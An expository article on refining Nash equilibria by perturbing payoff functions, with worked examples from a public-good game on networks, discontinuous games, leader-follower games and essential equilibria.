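# Equilibrium refinement by perturbing payoff functions

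## Games with many equilibria and the public-good game on a network

Game theory studies situations in which each player's result depends on the actions of all the players. Its main tool of prediction is the Nash equilibrium, a profile of actions, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Many games have several equilibria and some have infinitely many, so predicting that play will end at one may rule out very little. Perturbing the payoff functions is one way to narrow the prediction. The analyst changes the payoffs slightly, finds the equilibria of the changed game, and keeps the equilibria of the original game that these approach as the change shrinks to zero.

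### Games, equilibria and refinements

A game consists of a set of players and, for each player, a set of actions and a payoff function that assigns a number to every profile of actions. For example, suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each can keep left or keep right. Each gets 1 if they make the same choice and −10 otherwise.

A player's best response is the action with the highest payoff, given what the others do. If the other driver keeps left, the best response is to keep left. "Both left" is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and so is "both right".

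A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. If each driver tosses a fair coin to pick a side, their strategies form a third equilibrium. Against a driver who tosses a coin, left and right both have an expected payoff of −4.5, so neither driver gains by changing strategy. The payoffs come from an example in *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951), which proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies.

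That theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists but does not determine how many there are. In his handbook survey *Strategic Equilibrium*, van Damme (2002) reports a result of Gul and co-authors that, for almost all payoffs, a game with k ≥ 1 equilibria in unmixed actions has at least 2k − 1 equilibria in total. The drivers' game has two unmixed equilibria and one mixed, which is exactly this minimum.

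Multiplicity is a problem for one of the main arguments for Nash equilibrium. Nash reasoned that a rational prediction should be unique, and that players who know the prediction should have no reason to deviate from it. Any prediction that meets both conditions must be a Nash equilibrium. But as van Damme points out, the argument then requires a way to select a single equilibrium in each game, which the definition of equilibrium does not provide. For example, a driver who knows only that "both left" and "both right" are equilibria cannot tell which side to choose.

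A refinement is a rule that keeps some Nash equilibria of a game and discards the others. Another of Nash's examples shows why one might want such a rule. Two players each choose a or b. Both get 1 if both choose a, and both get 0 otherwise. The profile (a, a) is an equilibrium. So is (b, b), because a player who switches to a while the other stays at b still gets 0. Nash listed (b, b) among the equilibria and labelled it "an example of instability". One simple refinement forbids weakly dominated actions, meaning actions that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. It discards (b, b) because a weakly dominates b. It discards no equilibrium in the drivers' game, since neither side of the road dominates the other.

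Refinements come from several ideas about what makes an equilibrium credible. In *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium*, Govindan and Wilson describe one group that requires players to act rationally at each stage of the game, and another that examines perturbed games in which every contingency has positive probability.

Perturbing payoffs is closely related to that second idea. A perturbed game has the same players as the original and slightly different payoff functions. A perturbing sequence is a sequence of perturbed games whose payoff functions converge to those of the original game, and a survivor is an equilibrium of the original game that is a limit of equilibria along the sequence. In Nash's example, whether (b, b) survives depends on which perturbations the analyst allows. Suppose a player receives a small payment ε for choosing a while the other chooses b. Then a is strictly better than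 b whatever the other player does, so (a, a) is the only equilibrium for every positive ε, and (b, b) does not survive. Suppose instead that both players receive ε at (b, b). Then (b, b) is an equilibrium of every perturbed game, so it survives.

### The public-good game

Two-by-two games like these are convenient, but their equilibria are usually few and far apart. Bramoullé and Kranton (2007), in *Public goods in networks*, studied a game with a richer set of equilibria, in which a good benefits the people connected to whoever provides it. The players are the nodes of a network, and a link joins two players who benefit from each other's effort. For example, a farmer who tries out a new seed bears the cost of the trial, and the neighbours learn from the result for free. Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, cite evidence that farmers did free-ride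 in this way when new seeds reached India during the Green Revolution.

Each player i chooses an effort xᵢ, which can be any number from 0 upward. Write sᵢ for the total effort of i's neighbours. Player i's payoff is

b(xᵢ + δsᵢ) − c·xᵢ.

Each unit of effort costs c. The benefit function b is increasing, but each further unit adds less than the one before. The substitution rate δ is the amount of a player's own effort that one unit of a neighbour's effort replaces. At δ = 0 neighbours are irrelevant, and at δ = 1 a neighbour's effort is as good as one's own. The condition b′(1) = c sets the unit of measurement so that a player with no help from anyone makes an effort of exactly 1.

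The best response follows from the derivative of the payoff with respect to xᵢ, which is b′(xᵢ + δsᵢ) − c. Because b′ falls as its argument rises and equals c at 1, the derivative is positive while xᵢ + δsᵢ is below 1 and negative once it is above 1. A player therefore wants the total, own effort plus the discounted effort of neighbours, to reach 1. If neighbours contribute less than that, the player makes up the difference. If they already contribute 1 or more, the player would like to reduce effort further but cannot go below zero. So the best response is

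max{1 − δsᵢ, 0}.

Neither b nor c appears in it, except through the unit of measurement, so the equilibria depend only on the network and on δ. No player ever mixes, because the payoff is strictly concave in own effort and there is therefore a single best effort against anything the neighbours might do, random or not.

A profile is a Nash equilibrium when xᵢ = max{1 − δsᵢ, 0} for every player i. Some players are then active, meaning that their effort is positive. *Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria* (Bervoets and Faure, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of inactive player. A strictly inactive player has δsᵢ > 1 and would stay inactive if a neighbour reduced their effort slightly. A weakly inactive player has δsᵢ = 1 and would become active if a neighbour reduced their effort at all.

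### Three small networks

Set δ = 1, the case of perfect substitutes. Three networks are small enough to solve by hand.

When two players share one link, the equilibrium conditions are x₁ = max{1 − x₂, 0} and x₂ = max{1 − x₁, 0}. No best response exceeds 1, so 1 − x₁ and 1 − x₂ are never negative in equilibrium, and both conditions reduce to x₁ + x₂ = 1. The equilibria are therefore exactly the profiles (α, 1 − α) with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

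The equilibrium condition fixes the players' total effort but not how they divide it, so each player's payoff differs across these equilibria. For example, let b(y) = 2 ln(1 + y) and c = 1, which satisfies b′(1) = c. At (1, 0), the first player's payoff is about 0.39 and the second's is about 1.39. At (0, 1), these payoffs are reversed.

**The line of three.** Player 2 stands in the middle, with links to players 1 and 3. The two end players face the same neighbour, so x₁ = x₃ = 1 − x₂. Putting this into the middle player's condition gives

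x₂ = max{1 − 2(1 − x₂), 0} = max{2x₂ − 1, 0}.

If x₂ is positive, then x₂ = 2x₂ − 1, so x₂ = 1 and the end players make no effort. If x₂ is zero, the right-hand side is max{−1, 0} = 0, so zero is also a solution, and the end players each make an effort of 1. The line therefore has two equilibria, (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). The middle player is strictly inactive at (1, 0, 1) because the neighbours provide 2 units, while each end player at (0, 1, 0) receives exactly 1 and is only weakly inactive.

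**The ring of four.** Each player has links to the two players alongside. Players 1 and 3 have the same neighbours, namely 2 and 4, so their efforts are equal; call that effort p. Players 2 and 4 likewise share an effort q. What remains is

p = max{1 − 2q, 0} and q = max{1 − 2p, 0}.

If p and q are both positive, then p + 2q = 1 and 2p + q = 1, so p = q = 1/3. If p = 0, the second condition gives q = 1, and these values satisfy the first. The case q = 0 is symmetric. The ring therefore has three equilibria: (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3). In the first two, every inactive player is strictly inactive.

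These lists belong to δ = 1; with δ slightly lower, for instance, the pair has one equilibrium in place of infinitely many.

### Specialised equilibria and components

An equilibrium is specialised when each player makes either the stand-alone effort of 1 or no effort. Both equilibria of the line are specialised. On the ring, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) are specialised, but the equal-effort equilibrium is not. On the pair, only the two extremes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are specialised.

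At δ = 1 we can find them from the graph alone. An independent set is a set of players with no links among themselves, and it is maximal if no further player can join without creating a link inside it. Give every member of a maximal independent set an effort of 1 and everyone else 0. Members have no active neighbours, so their best response is 1. Each outsider has at least one neighbour making an effort of 1, so the outsider's best response is 0. On the line the maximal independent sets are {1, 3} and {2}, and on the ring they are {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Every network has at least one such set, since we can start with any player and keep adding players who have no links to those already chosen until no one else can join. This is why Bramoullé and Kranton could show that every network has an equilibrium in which some contribute and others free-ride. The number of these equilibria can grow exponentially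 with the number of players, as Bramoullé and Kranton (2015) note in *Games Played on Networks*.

The pair has infinitely many equilibria, so we count components, which are maximal connected sets of Nash equilibria. A component may be a single point, in which case the equilibrium is isolated, or a continuum. The line has two components and the ring has three, all single points. The pair has one component, the whole segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

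At δ = 1, the pair is closer to the normal case than the other two examples are. Bervoets and Faure found a simple sufficient condition for a continuum of equilibria: the network has two maximal independent sets of the same size that differ in one member. Suppose the first set contains i where the second contains j. These two must be linked, because otherwise j could be added to the first set. Now let i make an effort of α and j an effort of 1 − α, while the members common to both sets keep making an effort of 1. Players i and j together supply 1 unit, just as the pair does. Any outsider with a neighbour among the common members still has no reason to make an effort. Any other outsider must be linked to both i and j and so receives exactly 1 from them. Every α from 0 to 1 therefore gives an equilibrium.

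Bervoets and Faure then ran this test on every distinct connected network of four to ten players. With four players, four of the six networks pass, and the ring and the star (one centre with three neighbours) fail. With ten players, 99.5 percent of about 11.7 million networks pass. These figures are lower bounds on the share of networks with a continuum of equilibria, because the condition is not necessary. The ring of six players, for example, fails the test but still has a continuum. A method for choosing among equilibria that works only on isolated points would therefore leave out most networks in the perfect-substitutes case.

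### The potential

One more tool makes this game tractable. A potential is one function of all actions whose maximisation by each player separately reproduces that player's best response. For the network game it is

P(x) = Σxᵢ − ½Σxᵢ² − ½δ·x′Gx.

Here G is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 in row i and column j if i and j share a link and a 0 otherwise. The term x′Gx adds up the products xᵢxⱼ over all linked players and counts each link twice, which the factor ½ corrects. With everyone else's effort held fixed, the derivative of P with respect to xᵢ is 1 − xᵢ − δsᵢ, which is positive when xᵢ is below 1 − δsᵢ and negative when it is above. So the xᵢ that maximizes P is max{1 − δsᵢ, 0}, the same as player i's best response in the game.

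Some authors reserve the word "potential" for an exact potential, a function that changes by exactly as much as the deviating player's payoff. P is an exact potential for a different game, with the quadratic payoff xᵢ − ½xᵢ² − δxᵢsᵢ. The public-good game has the same best responses as that quadratic game and hence the same equilibria. In the public-good game, P and a player's payoff are maximized at the same effort, given the others' efforts, but can change by different amounts. With the logarithmic benefit used above, a player without help who goes from no effort to full effort gains about 0.39, while P rises by 0.5. Bervoets and Faure therefore call P a best-response potential for the public-good game.

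The formula also requires links to run both ways with equal strength. Bayer, Kozics and Szőke (2021), in *Best-response dynamics in directed network games*, showed that when links are unequal, a quadratic potential of this kind exists only if rescaling each player's effort can make the links symmetric.

At an equilibrium, P equals half the total effort. Each player has either xᵢ = 0 or xᵢ + δsᵢ = 1, so xᵢ(1 − xᵢ − δsᵢ) = 0. Summing over players gives Σxᵢ = Σxᵢ² + δ·x′Gx, and substituting this into the formula for P gives P = ½Σxᵢ.

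| Network (δ = 1) | Equilibrium | Specialised? | Component | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | (α, 1 − α), 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 | only at α = 0 and α = 1 | continuum | 1/2 |
| Line of three | (1, 0, 1) | yes | single point | 1 |
| Line of three | (0, 1, 0) | yes | single point | 1/2 |
| Ring of four | (1, 0, 1, 0) | yes | single point | 1 |
| Ring of four | (0, 1, 0, 1) | yes | single point | 1 |
| Ring of four | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | no | single point | 2/3 |

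The unequal values on the line and the ring are consistent with equilibrium because an equilibrium only has to maximise P one player at a time. A joint move by several players can still raise P further. Bramoullé and colleagues state the general result that the Nash equilibria are the maxima and saddle points of P over all profiles of non-negative efforts.

Bervoets and Faure proved, however, that P is constant across the equilibria within a component. Its value at an equilibrium is half the total effort, so total effort is constant within a component too. P therefore gives no reason to prefer (1, 0) to (1/2, 1/2) on the pair, although the two players would hardly be indifferent between them.

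## Why limits of equilibria are equilibria, and when they are not

The potential does not select among the pair's equilibria, but a small change in δ does. For any δ below 1 the pair has a single equilibrium, in which both players make an effort of 1/(1 + δ), and as δ rises to 1 this effort falls to 1/2. The limit, (1/2, 1/2), is an equilibrium at δ = 1 because every limit of equilibria is an equilibrium when payoffs are continuous and action sets are compact (for sets of numbers, closed and bounded). The converse is false, since (1, 0) is also an equilibrium at δ = 1 but no equilibrium for δ below 1 is near it.

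### When one game is close to another

Take two games with the same players and actions, and with payoff functions uᵢ and vᵢ. The distance between them is the largest payoff difference,

d(u, v) = max over players i of sup over profiles x of |uᵢ(x) − vᵢ(x)|.

*Approximation results for discontinuous games with an application to equilibrium refinement* (Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean, 2012) uses this distance, so a perturbing sequence is a sequence of games whose distance from the original game tends to zero. Stricter distances, such as one that also compares the slopes of the payoff functions, admit fewer perturbing sequences.

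A limit of equilibria may fail to be an equilibrium if the payoffs converge only at each profile separately. Suppose a single player picks a number x from 0 to 1 and receives x, so the best choice is 1. In the nth perturbed game, add to the payoff a narrow spike of height 2 that starts at 0, peaks at 1/n and ends at 2/n. At any fixed x the spike has no effect once n is large enough, so the payoff there converges to x. But the best choice in the nth game is 1/n, which tends to 0, the worst choice in the original game. The largest difference between the perturbed and original payoffs is 2 for every n, so this is not a perturbing sequence.

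### The closed-graph property

Let dₙ be the distance between the nth perturbed game and the original, with dₙ → 0. Let xⁿ be an equilibrium of the nth game, and suppose xⁿ converges to x. For any player i and any alternative action yᵢ, let (yᵢ, xⁿ₋ᵢ) be the profile in which i plays yᵢ and everyone else plays as in xⁿ.

1. Because xⁿ is an equilibrium of the nth game, uᵢⁿ(yᵢ, xⁿ₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢⁿ(xⁿ).
2. Replacing the perturbed payoffs by the original ones changes each side by at most dₙ, so uᵢ(yᵢ, xⁿ₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(xⁿ) + 2dₙ.
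3. Let n go to infinity. Since uᵢ is continuous, the inequality becomes uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(x).

Player i therefore gains nothing by moving from x to yᵢ. The player and the action were arbitrary, so x is an equilibrium of the original game. The "graph" in "closed graph" is the set of all pairs of a game and one of its equilibria, and the proof shows that it is closed, meaning that it contains the limits of its convergent sequences. *Stability of ideal Nash equilibrium points in generalized multi-criteria games, interval-valued games* (Deepan, Kumam and Chaipunya, 2026) extends the argument to games in which each player's options depend on what the others choose. In that setting, yᵢ may be unavailable in the perturbed games, so the proof must first find available actions that converge to it.

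The three steps do not use compactness, which serves only to ensure that a limit exists. Suppose a player picks any whole number and always receives 0, and let the nth perturbed game pay a bonus of 1/n for picking n. The nth game is at distance 1/n from the original, but its only equilibrium is n, so the equilibria grow without bound. Every whole number is an equilibrium of the original game, and none of them survives. With compact action sets, any sequence of equilibria has a convergent subsequence, so some equilibrium survives at least along that subsequence.

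All the games discussed so far meet these conditions. In a game with finitely many actions, the sets of mixed strategies are compact and expected payoffs are continuous. In the public-good game, efforts have no upper limit, but no best response exceeds 1, so capping efforts at 2 makes the action sets compact without changing the equilibria.

### Equilibria with nothing nearby

The smallest example of the converse failing has one player and two actions, a and b, both with payoff 0. Both actions are equilibria. If a's payoff is raised to 1/n, a is the only equilibrium of every perturbed game, so a is a limit of equilibria and b is not. Raising b's payoff instead reverses the result. If a's payoff is raised for odd n and b's for even n, the equilibria alternate between a and b, so the sequence does not converge, but each action is the limit of a subsequence.

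The set of equilibria is upper semicontinuous at a game if every limit of equilibria of games approaching it is an equilibrium of that game. It is lower semicontinuous if every equilibrium of the game is a limit of equilibria along every sequence of games approaching it. These sequential definitions assume compact action sets. The closed-graph property implies upper semicontinuity. This allows the equilibrium set to grow at the limit of a sequence of games, as it does at the tie between a and b, but an equilibrium that persists along the sequence remains an equilibrium at the limit.

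Feinstein (2020), in *Continuity and sensitivity analysis of parameterized Nash games*, gives an example in which two players each choose a number from 0 to 1. Player 2's best response is to copy player 1, and player 1's best response is t times player 2's number, or 1 if that product exceeds 1. The only equilibrium is (0, 0) when t is below 1, and the equilibria are (0, 0) and (1, 1) when t is above 1. At t = 1, every profile with equal numbers is an equilibrium. Of these, only (0, 0) is a limit of equilibria as t approaches 1 from below, and only (0, 0) and (1, 1) are limits as t approaches 1 from above. An equilibrium such as (1/2, 1/2) is not a limit from either side.

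Where the equilibrium set is lower semicontinuous, every equilibrium survives every perturbing sequence, so the method discards nothing. This is the usual case. Deepan and colleagues show that the set is both upper and lower semicontinuous at most games that have an equilibrium. The exceptions are negligible in a topological sense, and every game has well-behaved games arbitrarily close to it. The drivers' game is well behaved: any small enough change to its payoffs leaves an equilibrium near each of the original three, so no perturbing sequence can rule out left or right. An equilibrium is called essential if every sufficiently near game has an equilibrium close to it. Exceptional games are still not rare in practice, because modellers build ties into them. For example, δ = 1 is one of infinitely many possible values, but it is the natural choice when a neighbour's seed trial is exactly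 as informative as one's own.

Discarding equilibria also depends on requiring exact equilibria in the perturbed games. Call a profile an ε-equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. Step 2 of the proof showed that an equilibrium of the nth perturbed game is a 2dₙ-equilibrium of the original. By the same reasoning, every equilibrium of the original is a 2dₙ-equilibrium of the nth perturbed game. Taking limits of these approximate equilibria would therefore keep every equilibrium of the original game. Feinstein proves a more general version and applies it to games whose payoffs are estimated, where looking only for exact equilibria of the estimated game may miss some equilibria of the true one. Looking for approximate equilibria avoids this problem. In a footnote to *The Existence of Perfect Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, Carbonell-Nicolau (2011) makes the corresponding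 point about perturbations in which players make small mistakes.

A weakness in the case for discarding b is that it relies on the assumption that players respond to payoff differences however small. In the nth perturbed game, playing b lowers the player's payoff by only 1/n, so someone who doubts that assumption has little reason to rule b out.

### Payoffs that jump

Only step 3 of the proof uses the continuity of payoff functions, and in many economic models these functions are discontinuous. *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* (Reny, 2020) mentions that a firm's profit drops abruptly when its price rises above its cheapest rival's, and that a bidder's payoff jumps when a bid becomes high enough to win.

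A limit of equilibria can fail to be an equilibrium. Suppose a single player picks x from 0 to 1 and receives x, except that picking exactly 1 gives a payoff of 0. This game has no equilibrium, since the player can improve on any x below 1 by choosing a slightly larger one. If we cap the payoff at 1 − 1/n, the distance between the capped game and the original is 1/n, and any x from 1 − 1/n up to but not including 1 is an equilibrium of the capped game. As n grows, these equilibria converge to 1, which is not an equilibrium of the original game because its payoff is 0.

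Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean found a condition that excludes such cases, limit better-reply security. It applies whenever a sequence of profiles xⁿ converges to a profile x that is not an equilibrium and each player i's payoff along the sequence converges to a number γᵢ. The condition requires that, for some player i and some fixed η > γᵢ, there are infinitely many n for which player i has a reply to xⁿ₋ᵢ with a payoff of at least η. The reply may change with n. The game just described violates the condition because the payoff along xⁿ = 1 − 1/n converges to 1, the limit is not an equilibrium, and no action gives a payoff above 1.

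When payoffs are bounded, the condition replaces continuity in step 3. Suppose equilibria xⁿ of the perturbed games converge to x. By step 2, no player can gain more than 2dₙ by deviating from xⁿ in the original game, and 2dₙ tends to zero. If a player had a reply that always gained at least some η > 0, that gain would eventually exceed 2dₙ. So no player has such a reply, and by the condition x is an equilibrium.

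No weaker condition guarantees that limits of equilibria of perturbed games are equilibria of the original game. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean prove that their condition holds exactly when every limit of εₙ-equilibria of the original game, with εₙ → 0, is an equilibrium. If a sequence of εₙ-equilibria xⁿ converges to a profile that is not an equilibrium, adding εₙ to every player's payoff at xⁿ alone makes xⁿ an exact equilibrium of the perturbed game. The perturbations vanish as εₙ → 0, but the equilibria of the perturbed games still converge to that profile.

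The condition is a weaker form of better-reply security, which *On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria* (Reny 1999) introduced to prove that equilibria exist. Better-reply security requires a single reply that still earns more than γᵢ when the other players deviate slightly from x. Price competition between two firms with equal unit costs meets this stronger requirement. Suppose the two prices converge to a common price above cost, with firm 1's price always slightly higher. Firm 1 sells nothing along the sequence, but a price slightly below the common one would win the whole market, and would still do so if firm 2 changed its price a little. A tie at the common price is therefore not an equilibrium, and firm 1 has the reply that the condition requires. Jumps in payoffs are harmless when a player who loses from the jump can avoid the loss with a small change in strategy.

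Limit better-reply security can also help to prove that an equilibrium exists. As Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean note, it is then enough to find one convergent sequence of εₙ-equilibria, with εₙ → 0 and convergent payoffs, because its limit is an equilibrium. But the condition does not guarantee that such a sequence exists. Reny's review describes a game due to Sion in which two players each pick a number from 0 to 1. Player 2 pays player 1 one unit if player 1 picks 0 and player 2 picks at most 1/2, or if player 1 picks 1 and player 2 picks more than 1/2. Otherwise nobody pays. At every profile one of the players could gain one unit by switching, so the limit condition holds easily, but the game has no equilibrium in unmixed actions. The game meets the other assumptions of Reny's existence theorem, so it must fail better-reply security.

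### When one player moves first

A different failure occurs in leader-follower games, even with continuous payoffs and compact action sets. The leader chooses x, then the follower observes x and chooses y. The follower's strategy is therefore a function φ that gives a reply φ(x) to every x the leader might choose. A strategy profile (x̄, φ) is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if φ(x) is a best reply to x for every x, including those the leader does not choose, and x̄ is a best choice for the leader given φ.

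In *Asymptotic Behavior of Subgame Perfect Nash Equilibria in Stackelberg Games* (Caruso, Ceparano and Morgan, 2022), the leader chooses x and the follower then chooses y, both from −2 to 2. The leader receives x + y and the follower receives −xy. The follower's best reply is 2 if x is negative and −2 if x is positive. If x = 0, the follower receives 0 whatever y is, so every reply is a best reply.

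The leader's payoff is x + 2 when x is negative and x − 2 when x is positive, so negative choices close to zero give almost 2 and positive choices give at most 0. If the follower answers x = 0 with y = 2, the leader's best choice is 0, which gives exactly 2. If the follower answers x = 0 with any lower y, the leader has no best choice, because a negative x closer to zero always gives more. So the game has one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the leader chooses 0 and the follower's reply to 0 is 2.

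Subtracting y²/n from the follower's payoff changes it by at most 4/n and makes the follower's best reply unique for every x. That reply is −nx/2 when x lies between −4/n and 4/n, and it is still 2 to the left of that interval and −2 to the right. Within the interval the leader receives x − nx/2, which for n ≥ 3 falls as x rises. The leader's best choice is therefore the left end, x = −4/n, where the follower replies 2 and the leader gets 2 − 4/n. This choice and the follower's best-reply rule form the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the nth game.

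As n grows, the leader's choice converges to 0. The follower's reply to each negative x converges to 2, and the reply to each positive x converges to −2. But the reply to x = 0 is 0 in every perturbed game, so it is also 0 in the limit. Against that limiting strategy, the leader gets 0 from choosing 0 and 1.99 from choosing −0.01. The limit is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, and so not subgame perfect. The original game has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium, as does each perturbed game with n ≥ 3, but the perturbed equilibria do not converge to the original one.

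The closed-graph proof does not cover this case because the follower's strategy converges separately for each x. In every perturbed game the follower replies 2 to the x that the leader chooses, but these choices converge to x = 0, where the reply is always 0. The leader's payoff, x + y, therefore jumps from nearly 2 to 0 in the limit, even though it is continuous in the two actions. The jump comes from a tie like the one between a and b, since each x gives the follower a one-player game and all the follower's actions tie at x = 0.

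Caruso and colleagues prove that if subgame-perfect equilibria of the perturbed games converge reply by reply, then changing at most the follower's reply to the leader's limiting choice x̄ turns the limit into a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the original game. The new reply is a limit of the follower's replies to the leader's equilibrium choices in the perturbed games. In the example these replies are all 2, and replacing the reply to 0 by 2 gives the original equilibrium. The theorem allows general perturbations of both players' payoffs, as long as the perturbed payoffs converge to the original ones and the follower's action set is compact.

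Under the same conditions, the problem does not arise for outcomes, meaning the pairs of actions that the players actually take. Any limit of subgame-perfect outcomes of the perturbed games is a subgame-perfect outcome of the original game. In the example, the outcomes (−4/n, 2) converge to (0, 2), which is such an outcome.

Either of two conditions is enough for the strategies themselves to converge to an equilibrium without correction. The first is that the follower has a unique best reply to every x in the original game. The second is that the follower's payoff, in the original game and in every perturbed game, is the sum of one term in x and one term in y. Under the second condition, the follower's preferred action does not depend on the leader's, so there is no x at which the reply can jump.

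## Surviving some perturbations or surviving all of them

Suppose a game has one player, who gets the same payoff from actions a and b. Raising a's payoff eliminates b, and raising b's payoff eliminates a. Whether an equilibrium survives depends on the sequence of perturbations, so a refinement must specify which sequences are allowed and whether an equilibrium must survive all of them or at least one. If every payoff change is allowed, a and b each survive at least one sequence, but neither survives them all. If the only change allowed is an increase in a's payoff, only a survives.

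Widening the class of admissible perturbations makes it easier to survive at least one sequence and harder to survive all of them.

### At least one sequence

If the analyst may change payoffs in any way, asking for one sequence discards nothing. The sequence in which every "perturbed" game equals the original already proves this. Insisting on games that really differ from the original does not help. Take any equilibrium x* of a game with bounded action sets, and change player i's payoff to

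uᵢ(x) − ε‖xᵢ − xᵢ*‖²,

so that each player pays a small penalty for moving away from x*. Suppose the others play their part of x*. By playing xᵢ*, player i avoids the penalty and gets uᵢ(x*). Any other action yᵢ gives uᵢ(yᵢ, x*₋ᵢ) − ε‖yᵢ − xᵢ*‖². The first term is at most uᵢ(x*), because x* is an equilibrium of the original game, and the penalty is positive. So x* is an equilibrium of the perturbed game for every ε > 0. If no two actions of a player are further apart than D, the penalty never exceeds εD², so the perturbed payoffs converge to the original ones as ε → 0. The equilibrium x* stays in place throughout and is therefore a survivor.

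The penalty also makes x* strict, meaning that any player who deviates alone gets a lower payoff. So accepting only limits of strict equilibria would still not rule out any equilibrium.

For mixed equilibria of finite games, the squared penalty makes payoffs nonlinear in the probabilities, so the perturbed game is no longer an ordinary finite game. A bonus avoids this problem. Whatever the others do, player i receives an extra ε for playing any action that xᵢ* plays with positive probability. These actions already tied for the highest payoff against x*₋ᵢ and still do after the bonus, so x* remains an equilibrium.

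*Nash Equilibria as Limits of Equilibria of Nearby Finite Games* (Dilmé, 2026) uses a similar bonus to complete the proof of a less obvious theorem about approximating games with infinitely many actions by finite games. The finite action sets fill the original ones ever more densely, and the payoffs on them converge to the original payoffs. Every Nash equilibrium of a game with compact action sets and bounded payoffs is a limit of equilibria of such finite games. The original payoffs may be discontinuous, as long as expected payoffs are well defined.

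The proof starts from an equilibrium σ in which player i earns Vᵢ, and draws a large random sample of actions from each player's strategy in σ. Each player's finite action set consists of that player's sample and the first n points of a grid that eventually comes close to every action. Each player chooses at random from the sample. Sampled actions are best replies to σ, so they earn exactly Vᵢ against σ and nearly Vᵢ against the other players' samples. If the samples are large enough, three conditions hold together with positive probability: the random choices are close to σ, every sampled action earns within 1/n of Vᵢ, and no grid action earns more than Vᵢ + 1/n. Some samples therefore meet all three conditions, and choosing at random from them is a 2/n-equilibrium of the finite game. Adjusting the payoffs of the sampled actions by at most 2/n brings each to exactly Vᵢ + 1/n. No other action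 earns more, so the approximate equilibrium becomes exact.

Without that final adjustment the theorem is false, even for continuous payoffs. In Dilmé's counterexample, two players each choose a number from −1, 0, 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. A player who picks a positive number a gains a² if the other picks 1, loses 2a if the other picks a/2, and otherwise gets 0. Picking 0 or −1 always gives 0. In one equilibrium, both players pick each positive a with probability a/4, and pick 0 and −1 with probability 1/4 each. The expected payoff of a is then a²/4 − 2a·(a/8) = 0, so all actions have the same expected payoff.

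Suppose both players are restricted to finite sets of actions and the payoffs stay the same. Let a be player 1's smallest positive action. If player 2 cannot pick a/2, then a carries no risk of a loss and has a positive average payoff, because player 2 sometimes picks 1. Player 1 would then never pick −1, but any equilibrium close to the original one gives −1 a probability close to 1/4. Such an equilibrium therefore requires player 2 to have a smaller positive action than any of player 1's. By the same argument, it requires player 1 to have a smaller one than any of player 2's. Both cannot be true, so the restricted game has no equilibrium close to the original one. Reducing the gain from the smallest positive action from a² to 0 restores the equilibrium, and this change shrinks to 0 as the action sets grow.

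The choice between one sequence and all of them also arises for grids. *Approximability of Infinite Games* (Dilmé, 2023) takes limits of ε-equilibria on finite grids as ε → 0, leaving payoffs unchanged. Suppose a single player picks s from 0 to 1 and receives s if s is rational and −s if it is irrational. On grids of rational numbers the best choices approach 1, and on grids of irrational numbers they approach 0. Dilmé proved that the choice of grid does not matter under two conditions. Every profile, together with its payoffs, must be a limit of profiles on any grid, and if some player has a profitable deviation on one grid, some player must have one on every other grid. Many auctions and models of price competition meet both conditions.

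### Every sequence

Wu and Jiang introduced the opposite requirement for finite games in 1962. *Essential equilibria in normal-form games* (Carbonell-Nicolau, 2010) gives it in a general form. An equilibrium x is essential relative to a class of games if for every r > 0 there is an η > 0 such that every game in the class within distance η of the original has an equilibrium within r of x.

An equilibrium x is essential if and only if it survives every perturbing sequence in the class. If x is essential, then along any such sequence the equilibria closest to x converge to x. If x is not essential, then for some r > 0 and every n, the class contains a game within 1/n of the original that has no equilibrium within r of x. These games form a perturbing sequence that x does not survive.

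Strict equilibria of finite games are essential. If every deviation lowers the deviating player's payoff by at least g, then changing each payoff by less than g/2 leaves the equilibrium in place. In Nash's example, (a, a) is therefore essential, while (b, b) is not, because slightly raising the payoff for playing a against b eliminates it. Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, uses a game with the same payoffs to ask students whether every game is essential, meaning that all its equilibria are essential.

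Wu and Jiang proved that almost all finite games are essential, meaning that every game with close enough payoffs has an equilibrium near each of the original game's equilibria. This is because a small change to a game can make equilibria disappear but cannot create new ones far from the old ones, and there is a limit to how often equilibria can disappear. To make this precise, we fix r > 0, cover the set of profiles with finitely many closed balls of diameter r, and list for each game the balls that contain at least one of its equilibria.

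1. If a game has no equilibrium in some ball, then no game close enough to it has one there either. Otherwise those equilibria would have a limit in the ball, and the closed-graph property would make it an equilibrium of the original game. So a small change can shorten a game's list but cannot add to it.
2. In any open set of games, pick a game with the shortest list. All games close to it have the same list, since none can have a longer or a shorter one.
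3. Take two of these games and an equilibrium of one. The other has an equilibrium in the same ball, so at a distance of at most r.

Such regions therefore exist inside every open set of games, and together they form an open dense set. The same argument gives an open dense set for each of r = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Every equilibrium is essential in a game that belongs to all of these sets. The remaining games form a meagre set, which is a countable union of sets that are not dense in any open set of games. In the space of finite games, this meagre set also has measure zero.

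The theorem applies when all entries of the payoff table can vary independently. Games with several stages often violate this assumption. If two strategies differ only at a point that play never reaches, they lead to the same outcome, so the table contains ties that no change to the payoffs of outcomes can break.

A game with enough tied payoffs can have no essential equilibrium. Suppose all payoffs in a finite game are 0 and each player has at least two actions. Every profile is then an equilibrium. Given any profile x, choose a player and an action that this player does not play with certainty in x. If that action earns an extra 1/n whatever the others do, the player must play it with certainty in every equilibrium of the perturbed game. However large n is, these equilibria stay at least a fixed distance from x, so x is not essential.

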